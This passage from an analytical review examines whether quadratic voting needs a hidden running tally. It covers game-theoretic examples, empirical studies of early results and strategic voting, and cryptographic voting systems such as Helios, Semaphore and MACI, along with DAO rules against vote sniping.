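Suppose one voter has $160 at stake and the other $100, and both know this. If the $160 voter goes first, they buy 10 votes for $100, and the other can't profitably respond. If the $100 voter goes first, they would need almost 13 votes to be safe, which would cost about $160, so they buy none and the other wins with a token purchase. The voter with more at stake wins in either order but would much rather go last. *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Konrad and Leininger, 2005) shows more generally that only the player with the lowest costs makes a profit,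 and that this player typically chooses to move late.

A visible count does not by itself make QV choose badly. Between two fully informed voters, it changes who pays and how much, but not who wins. The bad results above arise when early voters don't prepare for a late one, or when a large group shares the cost of deterrence so widely that deterrence costs almost nothing. No theorem shows which of these outcomes to expect when thousands of people vote over a week, each knowing little about the rest.

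### Spending credits instead of money

When votes were bought with money, the late household had a reason to hold back, because it could have spent every dollar on something else. Credits can only be spent on votes, so a late voter has no reason to hold them back from an issue unless they could win something better.

Suppose a voter has 100 credits to spend on two issues, and winning the first is worth 10 to the voter and winning the second is worth 6. If an extra vote is equally likely to matter on both, the voter does best by casting votes in proportion to these values, about 8.6 on the first issue and 5.1 on the second.

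A voter who can see the count learns that the first issue is out of reach and that their side is 7 votes behind on the second. The proportional split would lose both issues, but casting 8 votes on the second costs 64 credits and wins it. The remaining 36 credits can go anywhere, since nothing else is at stake. If each of the other voters' votes represented as much value as this voter's votes do under the proportional split, the 7-vote lead represented a net value of about 8.2. Overturning it for a gain of 6 to this voter leaves the group worse off.

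The voter doesn't need the exact count to depart from the proportional split. If an extra vote seems twice as likely to matter on the second issue as on the first, the best split changes to 6.4 votes on the first and 7.7 on the second. An opinion poll could be enough to give that impression. In a two-option majority vote, the same poll wouldn't change anyone's ballot unless voting took time, effort or money.

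With more issues, a late voter faces a packing problem, and may leave out the issue they care about most.

| Issue | Value to the voter | Votes behind | Proportional split | Votes needed to win | Credits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3.9 | 6 | 36 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4.7 | 8 | 64 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 7.9 | 10 | 100 |

The proportional split loses all three issues. A voter who can see the count can use all 100 credits to win either C, worth 10, or both A and B, worth 11. The best ballot therefore has no votes on C. Anyone who read this ballot as a statement of priorities, as the Colorado legislators read theirs, would conclude that the voter didn't care about C.

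Dimitri (2022), in *Quadratic Voting in Blockchain Governance*, gives an example with two voters who want opposite results on two issues. The first voter, here called Dora, has 13 credits and values the issues at 10 and 5. Emil has 9 credits and values them at 5 and 10. If they vote without seeing each other's ballots, Dora might cast 3 votes on the first issue and 2 on the second, while Emil puts all 3 of his votes on the second, so each wins the issue they care about more.

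If Dora can see Emil's ballot before she votes, she needs only one vote to win the first issue. That leaves her 12 credits, enough for about 3.46 votes on the second, so she wins both.

Emil could not have avoided this by dividing his 9 credits differently, because Dora can match any split on both issues with 9 of her own credits and use her remaining 4 to get ahead. Emil would gain nothing by voting last, because beating Dora's 3 votes on the first issue would take more than 9 credits. In this example, seeing the other ballot helps the voter with the larger budget. On a blockchain, where a voter's budget is usually the number of tokens they hold, that would be the richer voter.

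Dimitri also describes a case in which timing makes no difference. Voters with identical values and budgets decide a series of issues one after another. After each issue they see how everyone voted, and they find no reason to change their plans. But everyone votes simultaneously on each issue, so nobody votes late. The case shows that publishing the result of a finished vote can be harmless, but it doesn't address publishing the running tally of an open one.

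### A formal argument for secrecy

*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that QV requires a hidden count. It builds on Dimitri's model and distinguishes three rules called QV on blockchains. The table shows what happens when a holder of 100 coins backs two proposals equally.

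| Rule | How coins become votes | Votes for each proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The holder divides the coins, and each part yields its square root in votes | 7.1 |
| Type 2 | The whole stake yields its square root, 10 votes, and the holder divides those | 5 |
| Type 3 | The whole stake yields 10 votes, which count in full for every proposal the holder supports | 10 |

Type 1 is the credit form of QV used in the examples above. (The paper's abstract swaps the descriptions of types 1 and 2, but its definitions and proofs follow the order in the table.)

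For each proposal, let π be what success is worth to the voter and s the number of votes the voter casts. Let b be the number of votes that other people have cast on the proposal, and a the number of those that agree with the voter. Kovalchuk and colleagues take the voter's chance of success to be the share of all votes that are on the voter's side, so the proposal contributes

π × (s + a)/(s + b)

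to the voter's utility. The voter adds up these terms over all the proposals and chooses the votes that make the sum as large as possible. Under type 1, the squares of the votes must add up to the voter's stake.

The standard tool for a problem like this is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which introduces a number λ for the value of one more credit. At the best split, every proposal satisfies

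π(b − a)/(s + b)² = 2λs

The left side is the benefit of one more vote on the proposal. On the right, 2s is the number of credits that vote takes, and λ converts those credits into utility. The voter moves credits between proposals until the last credit adds the same benefit on each.

A voter needs to know a and b for every proposal to solve these equations, and a late voter can read them off the running tally. Kovalchuk and colleagues conclude that the results must stay secret until everyone has voted, and that QV therefore needs a privacy-preserving cryptographic protocol.

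The conclusion may well be right, but this argument gives it little support. The advantage can be small. For example, suppose a voter has 100 credits and values two proposals at 1 each. Other people have cast 20 votes on the first, 10 of them on the voter's side, and 100 votes on the second, 90 of them on the voter's side. The equations give a best reply of about 9.96 votes on the first and 0.88 on the second.

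| | Votes on first proposal | Votes on second proposal | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 7.07 | 7.07 | 1.537 |
| Best reply to the count | 9.96 | 0.88 | 1.567 |

Seeing the count changes the ballot a lot but raises the voter's utility by only 0.03, or about 2 per cent. If a majority decided each proposal, seeing the count would not raise the voter's utility at all, because the first proposal is tied and the second is winning by 80 votes, so the even split already secures both.

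In other cases the formula greatly understates how useful the count is. For example, the voter who was 7 votes behind on an issue worth 6 might have had 13 votes from other people on their side and 20 against. By the formula, casting 8 votes instead of 5.1 would raise the chance of success from 48 to 51 per cent, but in a majority vote it would turn certain defeat into certain victory.

The formula has this defect because it describes a share of the votes rather than a majority. It would suit a vote that divided a sum of money in proportion to the votes cast. It could also describe a voter who was unsure how others would vote, but the argument concerns a late voter who knows. The formula also changes what a sincere ballot looks like. In Dimitri's basic model, which uses vote shares too, identical voters spend credits in proportion to value, so their votes are proportional to the square root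 of value. With 100 credits and issues worth 10 and 6, a voter casts 7.9 and 6.1 votes, instead of the 8.6 and 5.1 that would be proportional to value. Dimitri points out that this departs from the proportional rule in the standard theory of QV.

The proof also contains a mistake. To show that their equations pick out a maximum rather than a minimum, Kovalchuk and colleagues rely on a lemma about symmetric matrices with a zero in the bottom corner, negative numbers in the rest of the diagonal and negative numbers beside the zero. According to the lemma, all such matrices are negative definite, which means that multiplying one on both sides by the same non-zero vector always gives a negative number. This is false for the 2×2 matrix with rows (−1, −1) and (−1, 0), because multiplying it on both sides by the vector (1, −1) gives +1.

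The result still holds for voters who cast no negative votes. As long as somebody opposes a proposal, each extra vote for it raises the voter's share by less than the one before. The total utility is therefore concave, meaning it curves downwards everywhere, so any split that satisfies the equations is the best available.

A larger gap is that Kovalchuk and colleagues measure only what the late voter gains, not what other people lose or whether the wrong proposals win. A voter with more information can choose a better ballot under almost any rule in which the best ballot depends on other people's votes. To judge whether hiding the count is worthwhile, one would want to know how much worse the decisions become when it is visible.

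The argument also doesn't depend on the quadratic cost of votes. Kovalchuk and colleagues repeat it for type 2, where the holder divides a fixed number of votes and each vote costs the same, and reach the same conclusion. It would also apply to ordinary token voting if holders had to divide their tokens among proposals. Dora would still have beaten Emil on both issues if each credit had bought one vote.

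By one measure, quadratic voting restrains a late voter more than a linear rule, in which each vote takes one credit. Under quadratic voting, a person who spreads 100 credits evenly over ten issues gets about 3.2 votes on each. Putting all 100 credits on one issue raises that to 10 votes, about a threefold increase. Under the linear rule, the same move raises the person's votes on that issue from 10 to 100, a tenfold increase.

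Under type 3, holders don't need to concentrate their votes, because their votes count in full for every proposal they support. If each proposal passes or fails independently, a holder should support every proposal they like, and the running tally is of no use to them, just as in a majority vote between two options. (If the proposals compete for the same money, supporting one can still hurt another.) But a type 3 ballot cannot show which of those proposals the holder cares about most. QV finds that out by making voters ration their votes, which also gives late voters something to gain from seeing the running tally.

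## Do real voters act on what they see of the count?

Real voters respond to early results, most clearly by staying home when the race looks settled. The evidence that they shift toward the leader is weaker. The evidence that they vote strategically is either disputed or open to other explanations, and most of it comes from settings unlike a quadratic vote.

### Staying at home

Before 2005, people in five French overseas territories west of the mainland could vote for president after learning who had won. Mainland polls closed at 8 p.m. on Sunday, when it was still morning in French Polynesia, and television channels immediately announced estimates that always put the leading candidates in the right order. The western territories have only about 1.5 per cent of France's voters, so they could almost never change the result. Since a reform took effect in 2005, they have voted on Saturday,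 a day before the mainland.

*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) uses the reform as a natural experiment. It compares the western territories with the eastern ones, which already voted before the mainland result was known and continued to do so after the reform.

| Average turnout in presidential elections | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
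| Eastern territories | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

Turnout rose everywhere, but by about 10 points more in the west on these rounded figures. Morton and colleagues put the difference at 11 points. When they add the mainland and earlier elections to the comparison, the estimate ranges from 6 to 18 points depending on how they allow for long-term trends.

The reform changed the day of the vote as well as what voters knew, and some people may find it easier to vote on Saturday. Parliamentary elections provide a check, because each territory elects its own members and the mainland result doesn't decide those races. Morton and colleagues found no significant effect in these elections. Their main estimate was 4 points, with a standard error of 5, and it fell to about zero when they gave larger territories more weight. The change of day is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the check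 is too imprecise to rule out that it explains some of it.

The study also measures how voters responded when the contest was practically over. In the first round of 2002, the western territories could have changed which candidate came second and reached the run-off, but only if the third-placed candidate had beaten the second there by a margin of a third of the territories' registered voters. Leaving that round out barely changes the estimate. We therefore learn little from the French evidence about how people respond to a close count, which in theory could raise turnout.

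Early results had a smaller effect in 2017, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before voting had ended in the second round of the French presidential election. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different times of day with the first round and with earlier elections, and finds a drop of around 3 to 4 percentage points after publication. A smaller effect is expected, since many people had already voted and others would not have seen the foreign reports.

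American researchers have studied the same question since the 1960s, because television networks often name the next president while people in western states are still voting. Their results conflict, partly because many of the studies rely on surveys of what voters remember. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms*, note that some respondents claimed to have heard the networks' announcements before they were made.

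Their own experiment avoids this problem because they controlled what each voter saw. They put 69 students into groups of three, reshuffled every round, and asked each group to decide by majority which of two jars the computer had chosen. Each student privately drew one ball, whose colour indicated the right jar 75 per cent of the time. Each member earned 50 cents if the group chose correctly and 10 cents if it did not, and anyone who voted paid 2 or 8 cents. In some rounds all three voted at once, and in others they voted in turn and could see the earlier choices.

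Much as theory predicts, the third voters abstained in 270 of the 283 cases where the count showed that voting for the jar they believed in would not change the result. When their vote could decide the result, because the first two had split or had both abstained, about two thirds of them voted. The rest made a costly mistake by abstaining, because a vote was worth 10 cents to the voter on average, more than either fee.

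Early voters followed the theory less closely. Under it, with an 8-cent fee, the first voter should always abstain and leave the last voter to pay.

| Cost of voting | Abstention when all vote at once: predicted | Observed | Abstention by the first of three: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 0% | 39% | 0% | 34% |
| 8 cents | 89% | 68% | 100% | 47% |

More than half of the first voters paid the 8 cents, although they knew that two others could still vote. They were also more willing to pay than people who voted simultaneously. The students were much better at seeing from the count that their vote was useless than at working out what later voters would do, which takes more thought.

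The visible count did not make the groups' decisions worse. Battaglini and colleagues measured how often a group chose the jar best supported by all three balls together, counting a tie as half a success. With the 2-cent fee, groups that voted in turn scored 85 per cent and groups that voted simultaneously scored 80 per cent. With the 8-cent fee, the scores were 77 and 73 per cent. Voting in turn did slightly better at both fees, but the differences are not statistically significant overall. It was also less fair, since later voters benefited at the expense of earlier ones.

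### Following the leader

When students in the jar experiment voted in turn, they voted against the evidence of their own ball in only 27 of 1,860 choices. This seems to count against the herding described by Ali and Kartik, in which people ignore their own evidence once one option is far enough ahead.

The experiment is a weak test of herding, however, because students could abstain and had to pay to vote. A third voter who was persuaded by two earlier votes for the same jar had no reason to pay for another. In Ali and Kartik's model everybody votes and voting is free, so a persuaded voter casts a ballot for the leader. Battaglini and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hung and Plott in which people could not abstain. They followed the crowd when the experimenters paid them for voting with the majority. This confirms that people respond to such a reward, but it doesn't show that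 many voters feel one in ordinary elections.

Late voters can also use early results to learn about the options, which they couldn't do if the count were hidden. For *Information Asymmetries and Simultaneous versus Sequential Voting*, Morton and Williams (1999) held laboratory elections modelled on American presidential primaries, in which states vote over several months. They gave voters unequal information about three candidates, one of whom would have beaten either rival in a two-way race. But in theory, whichever candidate is better known has the advantage when everyone votes at once. When people voted in sequence, some later voters used the early results to work out what the candidates stood for. According to Battaglini and colleagues, these voters made better-informed choices than people who voted simultaneously.

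The French reform offers a possible test, outside the laboratory, of whether voters join the leader. Morton and colleagues compared each candidate's lead on the mainland with their lead in the western territories. Before the reform, each additional point of mainland lead was associated with a western lead about 1.2 points larger. After the reform, it was associated with a western lead about 4 points smaller. They conclude that western voters had been following the announced winner and stopped when they no longer knew who it was.

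This is much less convincing than the result on turnout. The second figure rests on only four rounds of voting, two in 2007 and two in 2012. The conservative Nicolas Sarkozy led both rounds in 2007, by 5 to 6 points, and the socialist François Hollande led both in 2012, by 1 to 3 points. If the western territories simply leaned left, they would favour Hollande over Sarkozy, so the leader would do worse there in the year when the mainland lead was larger. That would produce the negative figure even if no voters cared about backing a winner. Morton and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people switched to the leader or the leader's supporters were just more willing to turn out.

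More evidence comes from California's 2008 presidential primary. The state makes some small precincts vote entirely by post, while people elsewhere can choose to vote on the day. Meredith and Malhotra found that candidates who had already withdrawn did better in the postal precincts, and that Barack Obama, the front-runner by then, did worse. The votes for withdrawn candidates show that people who vote early can miss important news. Obama's result is consistent with later voters joining the leader, but those voters had also seen more of the campaign, which may have persuaded them that he was the better candidate.

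### Adjusting the ballot

A scheduling poll on the website Doodle is a small approval vote in which each participant marks as many of the proposed meeting times as they like. Participants can usually see earlier answers, but the organiser can hide them. *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls* (Zou, Meir and Parkes, 2015) compared 345,297 open polls with 7,390 hidden ones, all created in the United States over three months in 2011. Participants approved 53 per cent of the proposed times in open polls and 39 per cent in hidden ones.

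Attributing this gap to the visible count would be a mistake, because the gap was already there before anyone had a count to see. The first person to respond has no earlier answers to look at, yet Zou and colleagues report that first responders approved more time slots than average in both kinds of poll, and by a wider margin in the open ones. Organisers also chose which kind of poll to hold, and those who hid the answers may have been arranging different kinds of meeting.

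Zou and colleagues looked at the eleventh person to respond in larger polls. This person was more likely in open polls than in hidden ones to approve times that were already very popular or very unpopular, but not times in between. The table covers only eleventh respondents who approved a time that all ten earlier participants had approved, and shows how often they also approved other times.

| Earlier participants who approved the other time | Approval in open polls | Approval in hidden polls |
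|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 of 10 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 of 10 | 44% | 55% |
| 5 of 10 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 of 10 | 70% | 69% |
| 9 of 10 | 76% | 76% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that people want to look flexible without ending up at an inconvenient meeting. Participants can seem helpful at little risk by approving a time that is very unlikely to win. Approving a time with middling support is riskier because it might still win.

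Zou and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating open polls with preferences based on the hidden polls. When simulated voters cared only about which time won, and approved all times they preferred to the current leader, approval rose for times at every level of popularity. When the voters also approved mildly inconvenient times that were either very popular or very unpopular, the simulation reproduced the real pattern. This supports the explanation less than it may seem to, because they designed the second rule to explain a pattern they had already seen.

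If they are right, the remedy might be to hide voters' names rather than the count. An open Doodle poll shows who approved each time as well as how many people did, and a hidden poll conceals both. Someone who marks a time that has no chance of winning to impress colleagues needs those colleagues to see who marked it, so removing the names could remove this motive even if the totals stayed public. Separating the two effects would require a third kind of poll that showed running totals without names.

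The other main evidence of strategic voting comes from the US Senate, where a clerk calls senators' names in alphabetical order. Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018), in *Backward Induction in the Wild?*, found that senators early in the alphabet were less likely than those late in it to vote with the majority of their party. They attribute this mainly to free-riding, as when Adams voted no and left Baker and Clark to pass the pay rise. The pattern is clearest in close votes, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Rejecting the party line* (2018).

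*Backward Induction in the Wild* (Spenkuch 2014), an earlier version of the research, covers almost 40,000 roll calls between 1857 and 2013. People with different surnames might differ in other ways, so Spenkuch compared each senator's votes at different places in the voting order. A senator called Baker moves down the order when a colleague called Young retires and someone called Adams arrives, regardless of Baker's own views. As the theory predicts, a senator's place in the order made no difference when the result was lopsided.

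Even on this account, senators planned far less perfectly than game theory assumes. They seemed to anticipate the votes of colleagues up to about fifteen places behind them, but no further. Spenkuch found no sign of strategic voting in a senator's first several hundred roll calls, and clear evidence only among those who had taken part in more than a thousand. If strategic voting takes that long to learn, people who vote once a year on a neighbourhood budget are unlikely to do it.

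An important weakness of the records is that they list how each senator voted but not when. Many senators arrive after the clerk has called their names, so alphabetical position shows who had the chance to vote early but not who did. Spenkuch's estimates were also so imprecise that the effects could be very small or very large.

Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, looked for the same pattern in the Senate from 2013 onwards, the House of Representatives and three state legislatures, and found it in none of them. The House result is not very surprising, because Spenkuch had also found nothing there and pointed out that the House has voted electronically, with no fixed order, since 1973. The Senate result is more damaging to the original finding, because Zelizer used a test better able to detect an effect. Zelizer also identified several limitations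 in the original analysis. Finally, Zelizer compared senators' votes with their constituents' preferences on some of the most prominent bills of the past two decades, and found no case in which a senator cast a deciding vote against those preferences.

It is safer to treat free-riding in the Senate as unconfirmed. Even if it occurs, it benefits senators who vote early, like Adams, not late voters who can see the count.

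### Blockchain votes and quadratic voting

Supporters of hidden tallies often point to large token holders. PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026*, a survey of voting systems on the Ethereum blockchain, describes two tactics that a public count allows. A large holder can vote heavily at the start, so that the result looks inevitable and others don't bother to vote, or wait until the last moment and reverse the result. PSE argues for private voting, and the survey's introduction gives no figures for how often either tactic occurs or succeeds. *Cicada* (Glaeser, Seres and colleagues, 2024), which describes the design of a private voting system, also says that public ballots can cause herding or discourage participation, but it cites earlier work and doesn't measure these effects.

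The evidence on turnout makes the first tactic plausible. People in France and in the laboratory were less willing to vote once they thought the result was settled, and voting on a blockchain also takes time and sometimes requires a fee. A large early vote is less certain to have the same effect, because a DAO's members may know that other large holders have yet to vote.

In a yes-or-no vote, seeing the count gives a large holder no reason to change sides, but it can help to vote late. Opponents who think they are winning may not vote, and then have no time to respond once the holder does. Angle, Origin, Frax and Lido have rules against this tactic, known as vote sniping, which shows that some DAOs take the threat seriously, but not how common it is.

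Researchers could test whether voters respond to the running count by using platforms that record the time of every vote. Counting the proposals on which a large holder reversed the result near the deadline would not be enough, because some holders are slow to decide and would have voted the same way at the same time without seeing the count. The evidence would be stronger if the same holders voted late more often in close races, or stopped doing so once their DAO began encrypting votes until the deadline. The comparison before and after encryption would still need care, because a DAO may start to encrypt votes after an unusually bitter dispute, and its next few votes might have been calmer anyway.

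None of the elections, polls and experiments described above used quadratic voting. French voters and senators had one vote each, and Doodle participants could approve as many time slots as they liked without using up a budget. These studies therefore do not test whether late voters will buy just enough votes to overturn a lead, or move their credits to the issues they can still win, which are the predictions that matter most for QV. On this evidence, the case for hiding the count in a quadratic vote rests on theory and on how people behave under other rules.

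The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give each volunteer 100 credits and a cash value for winning each of several issues, have them vote in turn, and show the running tally to half the groups. They would need to compare the groups' total winnings as well as their ballots, because the ballots alone would not show whether a voter who saw the count had rearranged a whole ballot for almost no gain or imposed a large loss on everyone else.

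## What has to stay hidden while voting is open, and who could leak it?

To stop late voters from acting on the count, a voting system has to keep the contents of every ballot unreadable until voting closes. Removing voters' names is not enough. Encrypting the contents solves most of the problem, but a late voter may still be able to copy an encrypted ballot, draw conclusions from who has voted, or get the count from an insider.

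### A secret ballot does not hide the count

Semaphore, a tool for anonymous voting on the Ethereum blockchain, hides who cast each vote but keeps the count public. According to PSE, which develops it, each voter creates a secret key and puts a commitment to that key on a public list of members. To vote, a member submits their choice with a zero-knowledge proof that they hold the key behind one of the listed commitments, without revealing which one. The proof comes with a tag that would repeat if the same member voted again, so nobody can vote twice.

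Semaphore does not encrypt the choice itself. If the courtyard used it, the noticeboard would show that somebody had voted for the shed and somebody else for the garden, without giving names. On Sunday evening the last household would still see 12, 12 and 5, and abandon the playground.

Shutter, which many DAOs use on Snapshot, keeps each choice sealed until voting closes, then publishes every ballot with the voter's identity. To hide the running tally, a protocol must prevent everyone from reading the ballots while voting is open, because anyone who can read them can add them up.

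| Property | What it prevents | Bearing on late strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot privacy | Linking a voter to the content of their ballot | Indirect: it does not hide the count |
| Running-tally privacy | Learning the count, or part of it, before voting closes | Direct: late voters lose the information they would act on |
| Ballot independence | Casting a ballot that depends on somebody else's sealed ballot | Limited: a late voter cannot follow or cancel a vote they are unable to read |
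| Receipt-freeness | Proving to others how one voted | Indirect: voters with proof could publish a reliable partial count |

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2017)5* (2017), which sets standards for electronic elections, also treats most of these as separate requirements. Under its standards, the system must not give voters proof of their vote to show others, disclose the votes for any option before the ballot box closes, or leave a way to link votes back to voters. Semaphore would fail the first two, since a voter can show how they voted by revealing the secret values behind their proof.

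A running tally can also reveal how someone voted. If the garden's total rises from 11 to 12 just after Ana's neighbours see her vote, they know she chose the garden. A system that shows the count therefore has to hide who is voting at each moment, as Semaphore is designed to do.

In a small electorate, even the final tally can reveal something about how a person voted. Tassa and Dery (2024), in *Towards Secure Virtual Elections*, give the example of Alice, who promises Bob her vote in a university senate election. If Bob gets no votes, he knows she broke her promise. They propose a system that reveals only the winners and never the tally. Preventing late strategic voting requires less secrecy, because the tally only has to stay hidden until the last ballot is in.

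### Copying a ballot without reading it

Ballot independence prevents voters from copying each other's votes. Without it, a member of the contractor panel who has not checked any references could resubmit a well-informed colleague's sealed ballot, casting the same vote without being able to read it.

Helios, a web-based voting system, did not have this property. Princeton students and the International Association for Cryptologic Research, among others, have used it for elections. A Helios ballot contains one encrypted number for each candidate, 1 for the voter's choice and 0 for the rest, with zero-knowledge proofs that the numbers are valid. The system posts the ballot on a public bulletin board next to the voter's identity. After voting ends, officials add up the ballots while they are still encrypted and decrypt only the totals.

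In *Attacking and fixing Helios*, Cortier and Smyth (2011) showed that a voter could copy somebody else's ballot from the board and submit it as their own. The ballot's proofs remained valid because they did not depend on who cast it. In their example, only Alice, Bob and Mallory vote, and Mallory copies Alice's ballot. Alice's candidate then has at least two votes, so the result reveals how both Alice and Bob voted.

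Mallory could also alter the ballot. In a race between two candidates, swapping the two encrypted numbers and their proofs turns a vote for one candidate into a vote for the other. Mallory could use this to cancel the boss's vote without knowing what it was.

Copying Alice's ballot helps a strategic voter much less than a running tally would. Mallory learns nothing from the ballot until the result comes out, and so cannot use it to judge whether a vote would be pivotal. Copying does more harm to Alice's privacy.

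In a larger election, the attack needs accomplices. Cortier and Smyth used the example of French legislative elections, where each polling station publishes its own result. At an average station in the suburb of Aulnay-sous-Bois, they expected 291 people to vote and a medium-sized party to get 38 votes. If 19 accomplices copied the ballot of someone who had voted for that party, the party's total would rise by half, which would probably be noticeable. They acknowledge that this model is naive. The Helios team replied that the risk was low because the accomplices would have to waste their own votes.

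*How Efficient are Replay Attacks against Vote Privacy?* (Mestel, Müller and Reisert, 2022) found a larger risk than this reply implied. The paper measured how well an attacker could tell which of two candidates a person had voted for, and showed that even a few copies of that person's ballot could seriously reduce privacy. By this measure, the loss depends entirely on the two least popular candidates, because a few extra votes for them are easiest to notice.

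Cortier and Smyth's remedy was to reject any ballot containing an encrypted vote already on the board. This stops exact and reordered copies, but others are harder to recognise because Helios's encryption lets anyone change the randomness in an encrypted vote, which makes it look new without changing its content. A sound zero-knowledge proof prevents this because only somebody who knows the vote can produce one. But a flaw in Helios's proofs let attackers get round this protection, and Mestel and colleagues reported that the latest version at the time still had the flaw.

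Even with sound proofs, a dishonest operator of the server that collects the ballots can tell Alice that her ballot failed to arrive, wait for her to vote again, and pass one of her two ballots to an accomplice. Including Alice's identity in the proof makes the ballot valid only for her, so the accomplice cannot cast it.

Cortier and Smyth had considered this stronger remedy but preferred to reject duplicates. Helios lets voters test the software that encrypts their ballots by making it open a few of them. If that software knew who was voting, a dishonest version could choose to cheat only the voters least likely to run the test.

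Smyth and Bernhard (2013) proved in *Ballot Secrecy and Ballot Independence Coincide* that any system in their model with ballot privacy, which they call ballot secrecy, must also have ballot independence. Intuitively, if Mallory can cast a vote related to Alice's, such as a copy, the result will contain extra information about Alice's vote.

The formal definition of ballot independence assumes an attacker who sees one sealed ballot on the board and can submit others. A system has ballot independence if no efficient attacker can make the other votes in the result noticeably more related to the sealed vote than to a vote drawn separately from the same distribution.

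The theorem bears on a dispute over whether independence is desirable. Some voters may want to vote the same way as someone they trust. The cryptographers Desmedt and Chaidos designed a way for Bob to copy Alice's vote with her help, supposedly without learning how she voted. Smyth and Bernhard argue that the design's security proofs do not support that claim.

Independence does not always guarantee privacy. Officials could prevent anyone from copying a ballot, but then publish what each ballot contained. Smyth and Bernhard originally proved that independence is sufficient for privacy under "practical assumptions", but the abstract of their revised paper, *Ballot secrecy and ballot independence*, claims this only for a special case. *Ballot secrecy* (Smyth, 2015) proved that independence is sufficient in systems where officials give a zero-knowledge proof that they counted correctly. *Is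 your vote truly secret?* (Manzano Kharman, 2023) extended the definitions to a wider class of voting systems.

These results offer limited reassurance about blockchain votes. Systems like Shutter deliberately give up ballot privacy once voting ends, so the theorem does not guarantee that their ballots are independent, and their designers have to prevent copying separately. Smyth and Bernhard's model excludes weighted votes, which most DAOs use. It also assumes that the result gives every vote cast, whereas a quadratic vote may publish only the totals.

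### What leaks around the encryption

Encrypting a ballot does not hide that somebody has cast it. Helios lists voters as their ballots arrive, and Shutter leaves voters' identities and voting power visible throughout the vote, according to PSE.

Suppose a DAO is voting on whether to hire a software firm, with one vote per token. The votes are encrypted, but a public list shows who has voted and how many tokens they hold. Near the deadline, the list contains the firm's founder, with 400,000 tokens, and 50 smaller holders with 3,000 each. The founder proposed the contract and has campaigned for it for weeks, so everyone can safely assume a yes vote. Yes is therefore ahead by between 250,000 votes, if all the smaller holders voted no, and 550,000, if they all voted yes.

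If nobody else is going to vote, an opponent with 200,000 tokens knows voting is pointless, and one with 600,000 knows they can defeat the proposal. An opponent with 300,000 would win only if at least 42 of the 50 small holders had voted no. The encryption leaves doubt only for opponents whose holdings fall within the range of possible leads.

The same list reveals much less if each holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens. The founder then has about 632 votes and the small holders together have about 2,740, so the proposal could be losing by about 2,100 votes or winning by about 3,400.

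If holders divide their credits among several proposals, the list does not show which proposals they voted on. Publishing the credits each holder spent on each proposal would reveal this. Anyone could also take the square root of those credits to find the number of votes in each ballot, so only the direction of the votes would remain hidden.

Ballots' arrival times can also hint at how people voted. If the courtyard's gardening club meets on Wednesday evening and nine sealed ballots come in during the next hour, the neighbours can guess what most of them contain.

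One remedy is to hide voters' identities as well as their choices. *Building Cicada*, from a16z crypto, suggests combining Cicada, which hides the count, with Semaphore, which lets voters prove membership anonymously. This works best when everyone has the same voting power. If the system shows each ballot's weight, a holder with an unusual number of tokens is easy to recognise.

Organisers may want to keep some of this information public. Many DAOs require a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a proposal to pass, and their members like to see how close a proposal is to reaching it. In the voting system MACI, outsiders cannot tell how many valid votes have arrived, because voters can send replacement ballots that look like any others. As PSE points out, MACI therefore cannot show progress towards a quorum while voting is open.

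Under some rules, showing progress towards the quorum reveals part of the count. OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, the manual for a set of ready-made voting contracts, describes a setting that counts only votes in favour towards the quorum. With a quorum of 100,000, announcing that a proposal had reached it would reveal at least 100,000 votes in favour.

### Holding back the count without cryptography

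In a paper election, ballots stay in a locked box, so nobody knows the count until officials open it. Exit polls are the main source of early results, and France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, India and Singapore make it a crime to publish them before voting ends.

These laws restrict publication, but pollsters and their clients still have the figures while people are voting. The laws also do little to stop foreign publishers, as the Belgian and Swiss reports on the 2017 French election showed. In the United States, where the First Amendment protects exit polls, broadcasters voluntarily wait until a state's polls close before naming its winner. They can still report results from the east while people in the west are voting.

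In an electronic vote, an operator who can read the ballots can find out the count at any time. The simplest precaution is not to display it, as in the original Colorado system. The Council of Europe's stricter standard forbids disclosing the count to anyone, including officials, until the ballot box has closed. An operator who can read the ballots can promise to meet this standard, but voters cannot check, because looking at the count may leave no trace they can see.

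Under quadratic voting, a voter can gain a lot by seeing the running count. The courtyard household with $100 at stake lost $25 when the count was hidden and gained $19 when it was visible. Seeing the count was therefore worth $44 to that household, and someone working for the operator could have sold it the count.

Voters also have to trust such an operator to count correctly and publish the result. According to a16z crypto, the people who run the count in most cryptographic designs cannot falsify it, but they can prevent a result by going offline. Some designs also let them read individual votes.

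A different approach is to leave the count public and extend the deadline, which gives other voters time to respond. OpenZeppelin's late-quorum extension guarantees a minimum period of voting after a proposal reaches its quorum. *Understanding the Voting Extension*, a post on the forum of the blockchain project ZKsync, gives the example of a seven-day vote with a three-day extension. If the proposal reaches its quorum by the fourth day, the deadline doesn't change. If it reaches its quorum on the fifth, sixth or seventh day, voting continues for one, two or three extra days, respectively.

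The contract applies this rule automatically, so voters do not have to trust an operator to enforce it. But the rule extends voting only when a proposal reaches its quorum late, not when the result changes late. If a proposal reaches its quorum on the second day, a large holder can still reverse the result in the last minute of the seventh day. A proposal also reaches its quorum only once, so a large holder can wait to vote until the end of the extended period without triggering another extension.

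Nouns, a DAO, designed a rule against vote sniping, set out in *Nouns DAO V3 Spec*. If a late vote in favour turns a losing proposal into a winning one, an extra period begins in which people who have not yet voted can vote against it. The suggested length is three days.

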